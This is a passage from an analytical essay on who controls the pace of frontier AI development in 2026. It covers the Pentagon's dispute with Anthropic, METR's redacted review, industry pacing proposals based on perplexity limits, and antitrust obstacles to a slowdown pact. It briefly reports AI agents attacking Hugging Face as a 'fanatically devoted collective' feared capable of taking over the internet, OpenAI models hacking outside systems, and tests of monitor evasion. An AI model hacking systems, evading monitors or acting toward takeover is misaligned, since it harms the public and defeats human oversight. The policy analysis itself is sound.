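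OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was less contentious. The company had shown the model's capabilities to the government beforehand. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it announced that at the government's request only "a small group of trusted partners" would get access at first, and that it had given officials their names. It called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. A request had failed with Anthropic earlier in the month, but OpenAI complied, having just seen what could follow a refusal. OpenAI was also helping the administration work out how the voluntary framework for future releases would operate, and may have cooperated partly to gain more influence over it.

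### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the earlier dispute, Anthropic wanted the limits. It sold its Claude models to the American military but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude for defence work. One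 of the laws Hegseth relied on dates from 2018, when Congress was worried about foreign suppliers such as the Chinese company Huawei.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In California, a federal judge ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary.

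Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to reconsider it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

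So far, the Pentagon has been able to stop buying Claude but not to get it on its own terms. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and lost the military's business. Any supplier may turn down a contract, so this refusal doesn't give Anthropic the power of a state. Katsas's reasoning, however, rests on an unusual feature of AI models. An army can take apart a tank it buys, but when it buys access to a model, it depends on the developer to keep the model working as promised. The majority accepted that this dependence was itself a danger to national security.

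### What the companies know and governments do not

A government can withdraw a model without understanding it. To decide whether it should, officials need information that mostly sits inside the companies.

Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, the nonprofit that had examined the agents in the Hugging Face incident, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. California's proposed cap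 on recursive self-improvement would depend on estimates like these.

The public can see the conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, although it has suggested that companies should track how they divide their compute. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

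Readers of Anthropic's own reports were in a similar position. In its public risk report that August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public statement was defensible but left out this uncertainty. The omission mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

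Anthropic has not always used its powers over reviewers. It could have vetoed an earlier METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. But that review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it contained less that a competitor could use.

Anthropic says it made the November redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. For anyone worried about a race, that is a serious reason not to publish the details, but it is not a reason to refuse to share them with a government in confidence. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026),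 replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Commons committees can demand documents but have very weak means of punishing a refusal, whereas the European Commission can fine a company that withholds them. Much of the companies' control over information therefore comes from gaps in the law that legislators could close. Access alone would not be enough, however. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

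### Shared experts and shared growth

People who can interpret such evidence are scarce, and the companies employ many of them. Matt Clifford, who had advised British prime ministers on AI and written the government's AI plan, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the summer of 2026 he accepted a job at Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told a parliamentary committee that officials first tried to keep him as chair by excluding him from decisions that could benefit the company. Clifford resigned four days after the job became public, but the minister kept him on for two more months while officials started looking for a successor. Nobody accused him of wrongdoing. The case illustrates how a government that needs AI experts often has to share them with the companies it might regulate.

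Governments also need the economic growth that AI investment brings. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. He added that without the AI boom, cheaper credit and electricity might have encouraged other investment. Even so, a president who slowed the industry would risk a recession and a stock market fall. *Architecture Without an Architect?* treats this dependence as a large part of the companies' power. The companies may not need to defy an order to slow down, because officials who fear the economic consequences may never issue one.

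### Beijing and its developers

Many Western writers assume that China's government has no trouble controlling its AI companies, because of its record with technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had stopped the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. The next year regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion).

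The Chinese government also has less visible ways to control companies. State investors hold "golden shares", stakes of about 1 percent that can come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Large private companies usually have a Communist Party committee. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. That September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

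These powers are better suited to forbidding things than to directing research. The leading Chinese developers are mostly private companies that compete fiercely for customers and engineers, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips after its success in January 2025. The engineers could not get a training run to work, so they went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model.

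Chinese companies also influence the rules. A draft of the 2023 regulation on generative AI required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. After companies and legal scholars objected, the final version required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that officials have been deliberately lenient because they want the industry to grow. Censorship is the exception, since the Party considers political speech a threat to its survival. In August 2025 the government set a target for more than 70 percent of the population or market to use AI devices and agents by 2027. City governments compete to attract AI companies by subsidising their computing costs, which gives local officials a reason to overlook problems.

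The Chinese government could probably stop a Chinese developer from training or releasing a particular model at least as quickly as the US government stopped Anthropic. It is less certain to notice the danger in time, because its rules do not require companies to register models they use only internally. Foreign governments should not assume that everything a Chinese laboratory does reflects a government decision.

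### State control in the oil industry

Governments have a longer record of controlling oil companies, and their control is nearly complete because states own all ten of the largest fuel producers. The Saudi state and its investment fund own more than 97 percent of Saudi Aramco. In January 2024 the energy ministry told Aramco to abandon a plan to raise its capacity from 12 to 13 million barrels a day, and Aramco complied. In April 2020, after the pandemic had sharply reduced demand, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other exporters agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of the world's supply.

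No climate treaty has produced a cut of that size so quickly. But the exporters made the cut to raise the price, and they restored production as demand recovered. Saudi Arabia gets more than half of its public revenue from oil, so its government wants roughly what the company's managers want. In Norway, by contrast, voters care about the climate, and the government has taxed emissions from offshore platforms since 1991. Yet the government also owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and continues to license exploration for oil and gas, most of which Norway exports. In both countries, ownership gave the government control of the producer but also a reason not to restrain it.

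American AI policy has moved somewhat in this direction. The federal government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The government would then earn money from exports that it restricts on security grounds. By then, in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer had come to worry less about companies escaping the state than about the two merging.

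### Being able to and wanting to

The American and Chinese governments can both stop a company in their territory from selling a model. They are much less able to judge what goes on inside a laboratory, though inspection powers and better-paid experts would help. The lack of these does not explain why the two governments have not done more with the power they already have.

The American government acted twice against Anthropic in 2026. In June it held back models it considered dangerous in foreign hands, then let them return within three weeks. In the dispute that began in January, it punished the company for restricting how the military could use its models. A government with the power to impose safety rules on a developer can also remove the rules the developer has set for itself. People who want governments to have firmer control of AI companies therefore need to consider how governments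 would use that control.

Corporate resistance is not always the obstacle. As White told the British committee, Amodei has asked legislators for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that wants a law is unlikely to defy it. Officials in Washington may still refuse to set one because they expect Chinese developers to carry on, and more power over Anthropic would not change that expectation.

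## Agreements among AI companies

If governments will not slow AI development, the dozen or so leading developers could try to agree on a pace themselves. They have made joint promises since 2023, and have been better at keeping promises to publish information than promises to show restraint.

### From Seoul to Anthropic's retreat

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

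Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and missed its own later deadline for the final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its commitments, and Google said it was honouring them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the signatories had not appointed anyone to judge compliance and each company set its own thresholds.

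Companies' earlier promises to the Biden White House, made in 2023, had a similar record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. The average score was a little over half. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, although a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how.

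The industry also has a permanent body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds safety research and publishes guidance on testing, but it does not set limits on what its members build. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

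Anthropic went further than its competitors in 2023, when its safety policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to consider a delay only if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

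OpenAI had added a similar escape clause to its framework in April 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies acted as Olson's theory predicts. A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing but prevents only a small part of the danger, so it will promise to pause only if the others do.

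### Amodei's three steps

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that all the companies slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. The models that attacked Hugging Face had also behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", which he feared could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months if it became more capable without becoming better aligned.

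His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

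Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean stopping training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are good enough for researchers to learn from.

The evaluators matter because an agreement between rivals lasts only if cheating is discovered quickly. Suppose joint restraint is worth $1 billion a month to each company for two years, or $24 billion in all. A company that secretly races ahead makes $4 billion a month until the others find out, and then nothing, because everyone is racing again. If they find out after three months, it has made $12 billion, half of what it would have made by keeping the agreement. Cheating is more profitable only if it stays hidden for more than six months. This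 calculation understates the incentive to cheat, since a company that has been caught may still keep its lead.

Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. This was a remarkable change of tone, but the laboratories had not agreed on how much to slow down.

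By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits, so that AI could not take over all the work of improving itself, and pace the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

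One speed limit he proposed would have a company wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. If a company could build a successor in 60 days with its newest model's help, a 30-day wait would lengthen the cycle to between 60 and 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November because of its concerns about self-improvement. That is more than a promise, but six weeks is short enough for a leading company to tolerate.

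### Pachocki's common limits

A pacing agreement needs something to measure, and on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text the model has not seen, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

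Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's abilities come from getting better at this kind of prediction. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors where the company stood, and expected further transformative capabilities once loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a specified safety milestone. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

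His figures suggest some urgency. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate but less than 14 months at the new one. But the newer rate is based on only a few models released within one year, so it could easily change.

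Loss has one advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws. It falls when a company finds a better training method as well as when it uses more chips, as a METR staff member notes in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Two models could predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but if one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 130, their average losses per token would be 0.90 and 0.69. The second figure would already be inside the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would also have to test their models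 on the same text, and OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code. A neutral tester would have to hold a secret text that no company had trained on.

Companies could also get around a limit on pre-training loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They consider a temporary limit on loss worth having but less useful than other pacing proposals.

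### Kaplan's reply

In his reply on 4 December, Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much reinforcement learning can improve a model's capabilities while its loss stays the same. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many capability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
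| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in ability despite nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. A model's loss therefore guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't rule out a higher one.

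Kaplan also objected that a cap would give companies a reason to train smaller models and then get more out of them through reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train. Capabilities might then jump when the limit was lifted, and the delay would have gained less time than it seemed to.

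Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research, and have embedded auditors check the results. The two scientists are closer than some headlines suggested, since Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his idea and had written of "other measurements" alongside perplexity. But they have not agreed on a number, and the companies would have to negotiate every measurement they add.

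### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most important American signatories of these agreements. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They include all five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, which list xAI as SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

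The Accord sets out four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. An independent board committee should receive reports from all these people and "ensure any issues" are fixed, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

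The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, names no penalties and sets no limit on the pace of development, though it mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the Accord describes can help only if executives listen to it. The board committee might make them listen, but the company chooses its board.

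A company that breaks its promise might still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when firms ignored their own privacy policies. It could in principle do the same for false claims about safety audits. But the commission would have to choose to bring such a case, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

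Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another joint document, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. It comes close to Bremmer and Suleyman's 2023 suggestion that AI companies should sign international agreements themselves. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The countries that signed have little direct authority over most frontier developers, so their signatures add little force to the companies' promises.

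### Why a slowdown pact could be illegal

None of these documents limits how fast a company may develop AI, partly because of competition and partly because of American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The plaintiff must prove that the companies made an agreement. Companies that behave alike have not broken the law if each made its own decision. For example, OpenAI may lawfully delay a model because its managers have read Amodei's essay and found it convincing. But if OpenAI and Anthropic promise each other to delay, they have made an agreement, even if nobody writes it down.

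The court then decides how strictly to judge the agreement. It condemns obvious cartels, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, without considering their justifications. It judges most other agreements by the "rule of reason". Under this rule, the plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, and the companies respond by showing how it benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that a court might treat a pause in development as a restriction of output. A court would probably judge a joint testing standard by the rule of reason instead.

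Antitrust law limits the use of safety as a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a case in which an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh that argument. The justices said that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and that only Congress can make an exception. AI companies could still argue that customers want safe products and that shared standards help to supply them. They could not easily defend pacing, because the argument for it is that competition itself is the danger.

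A case from the car industry shows why judges are suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls for more than a decade. The companies had presented the programme as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that met to discuss safety could likewise secretly agree to limit their spending on it.

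In such cases, prosecutors can seek fines of up to $100 million and prison sentences for executives, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 10 percent less to ten million people for a year, their losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million.

Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a complaint accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Amodei's remark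 seems to help the defence at least as much, because it suggests that his company may not have made an agreement yet. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing specific dates and limits.

### Exemptions and government backing

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" refers to the risk that the leading companies would use a pause to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and think that safety talks can be properly structured without an exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine, narrowly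 tailored safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies need special protection or clearer agency guidance.

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause among AI developers. In each, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, the other developers are told and pause related work, and everyone resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. In the first and mildest version, companies make no commitment and pause only under public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it finds a dangerous model. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause.

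*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that these versions would face different levels of antitrust scrutiny. If the companies make no commitment, a plaintiff may have no agreement to challenge. A contract removes that defence, and a shared auditor probably does too, since companies can form an illegal agreement through an intermediary. A legal duty to pause is the safest version, because companies that obey a law have not conspired with each other.

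Several kinds of partial protection fall between a contract and a law. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but consumers can still sue. Trump's signature on the Accord gives the companies no immunity either. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

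The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, under government supervision, and gives participants a defence in antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate supplies of masks and medicines. But that agreement was meant to increase supply, and nobody has tested whether the law would protect an agreement to produce less.

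State governments can also help, because federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. California could try to set up a pacing scheme for developers in its territory, with officials approving each limit. Congress could override the scheme and developers elsewhere could ignore it, but participating companies would have a much better antitrust defence than if they relied on a contract among themselves.

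Official backing would also make an agreement easier to enforce. Courts will not enforce an illegal contract, so companies in an unauthorised pact could punish a member that cheated only by resuming the race, whereas a government could fine that member. A government could also extend the agreement to developers that had refused to join.

### What happened to the climate alliances

Banks and insurers have already tried to coordinate on climate change without a law requiring it. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, but each bank set its own interim targets. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance followed in July 2021 and had about 30 members at its peak.

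Insurers were the first to withdraw. Munich Re left the insurers' alliance in March 2023, saying that pursuing its climate goals collectively would create a material antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the remaining members questioning whether their commitments were legal. Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and others left within weeks. The alliance dropped its requirement that members set targets, but still closed in April 2024.

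The banks stayed in their alliance for longer. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks had followed by early January 2025, just before Trump returned to office. The alliance relaxed its rules that spring, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in the summer. In October the remaining members voted to end it.

No court had found either alliance illegal, but the threat of litigation was enough to make members leave, especially since membership brought little profit and had become politically awkward. Government hostility could unsettle even companies that were cooperating with a regulator. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It closed the case the following year without taking action.

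The banks' promises may not have achieved much while they lasted. In *Business as Usual* (2024), the economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found no sign that banks with net-zero commitments had cut their lending to high-emitting companies more than other banks had.

AI developers have some advantages over the banks. There are far fewer of them, so each would notice if another left an agreement, and their executives say they fear the harm in question. Their legal position would be worse, though, because a common limit on AI development is an agreement to restrict something, whereas banks that chose their own targets could deny having made one. Members of a pacing pact would also give up much more than a bank that made a climate pledge and carried on lending.

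### Who should decide the pace

Some critics object less to the proposed limits than to the people proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any proposal that becomes inconvenient. The decision of February 2026 supports his claim about revision.

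Karpf is most persuasive about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who depends on the company for access, and perhaps for pay, is in a weaker position. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees around them, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

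METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic gives him some support. But METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted, and did, whereas Enron's investors had no such warning. Embedded evaluators can usefully tell the public that information is missing, but they cannot make the company supply it.

In November, a broader group took up the complaint in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and argued that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers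 to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its conduct is consistent. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, just as a government may want a climate treaty without cutting its own emissions first. But outsiders cannot distinguish such a company from one that calls for a slowdown because it knows that none will happen. A law would make motive less important. It would also give the decision to people whom voters can remove, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that some of them would use the power badly.

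### What the companies can do by themselves

Companies cooperate best when each gains from the others' good behaviour and gives up little itself. A warning about a new kind of attack is an inclusive good in Olson's sense, because every developer that receives it is safer and the sender loses little. The same applies to shared testing methods and incident alerts. Antitrust law seldom obstructs this kind of sharing if the companies do not exchange prices or release dates at the same meetings.

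AI companies can also influence one another without any agreement. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. The evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that cost a company less than losing good engineers. It is less plausible for a long delay to a profitable model, which costs more.

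Voluntary promises can also become the basis for legislation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Several companies had already been writing them for a year or more when the law passed, so legislators could see that the requirement was workable and the companies had less reason to resist it.

Pacing is different because each company gains by not slowing down when the others do. A private pact would need a common measurement, inspectors who could detect cheating within months, and a way to punish cheating without restarting the race. It would also have to cover developers that had not signed, including the Chinese companies and any rich newcomer such as Meituan. The CFC producers of the 1980s could not have controlled newcomers by themselves either.

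American companies can, however, jointly ask for a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors who petition the government together do not break antitrust law, even if the measure they want would restrict competition. The chief executives who endorsed a slower pace in September could take a joint proposal to Congress, including a specific number. The rule they asked for would bind their rivals as tightly as their own companies.

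## What one country achieves by regulating alone

If Congress passed the speed limit that some AI companies say they want, it would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. The effect on the world's risk would depend on three quantities: the country's share of the risky activity, the fraction of that risk the rule removes, and leakage. Leakage is the part of the removed harm that reappears in another country because of the rule. The worldwide reduction in risk is then:

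reduction = share × fraction removed × (1 − leakage)

What a country achieves by regulating alone depends heavily on its share of the world total. For example, if a bloc with 6 percent of the world's emissions, roughly the European Union's share, halves them and 10 percent of the cut reappears abroad, world emissions fall by 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent. If a country with 90 percent of frontier AI halves the risk from it, with the same 10 percent leakage, the world's risk falls by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 40.5 percent. With 60 percent leakage, the risk falls by only 18 percent, still more than six times the bloc's reduction. AI leakage would have to reach 94 percent for the two reductions to be equal.

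The 90 percent is not far-fetched. Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of capabilities since 2023.

### When risks do not add up

The formula assumes that risks add up, as tonnes of carbon dioxide do. If ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. A country that makes nine of them perfectly safe cuts that chance to 1 percent, a reduction of about nine tenths, as the formula predicts.

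If each of the ten developers instead has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.9 percent. A country that makes nine of them safe lowers that chance only by about half, to 50 percent.

The formula fails where a single careless developer could cause the whole harm. If nine careful developers each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one abroad has a 10 percent chance, regulating the nine perfectly removes less than a tenth of the total risk. The share in the formula therefore has to be a share of the risk, not of the compute. The formula works better for AI-assisted fraud and ordinary hacking, where each incident does its own damage, than for loss of control.

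### Why a government may decline

A government that considers only its own country will regulate alone when the country's share of the benefit exceeds the cost of compliance plus the value of any lead it loses over its rivals.

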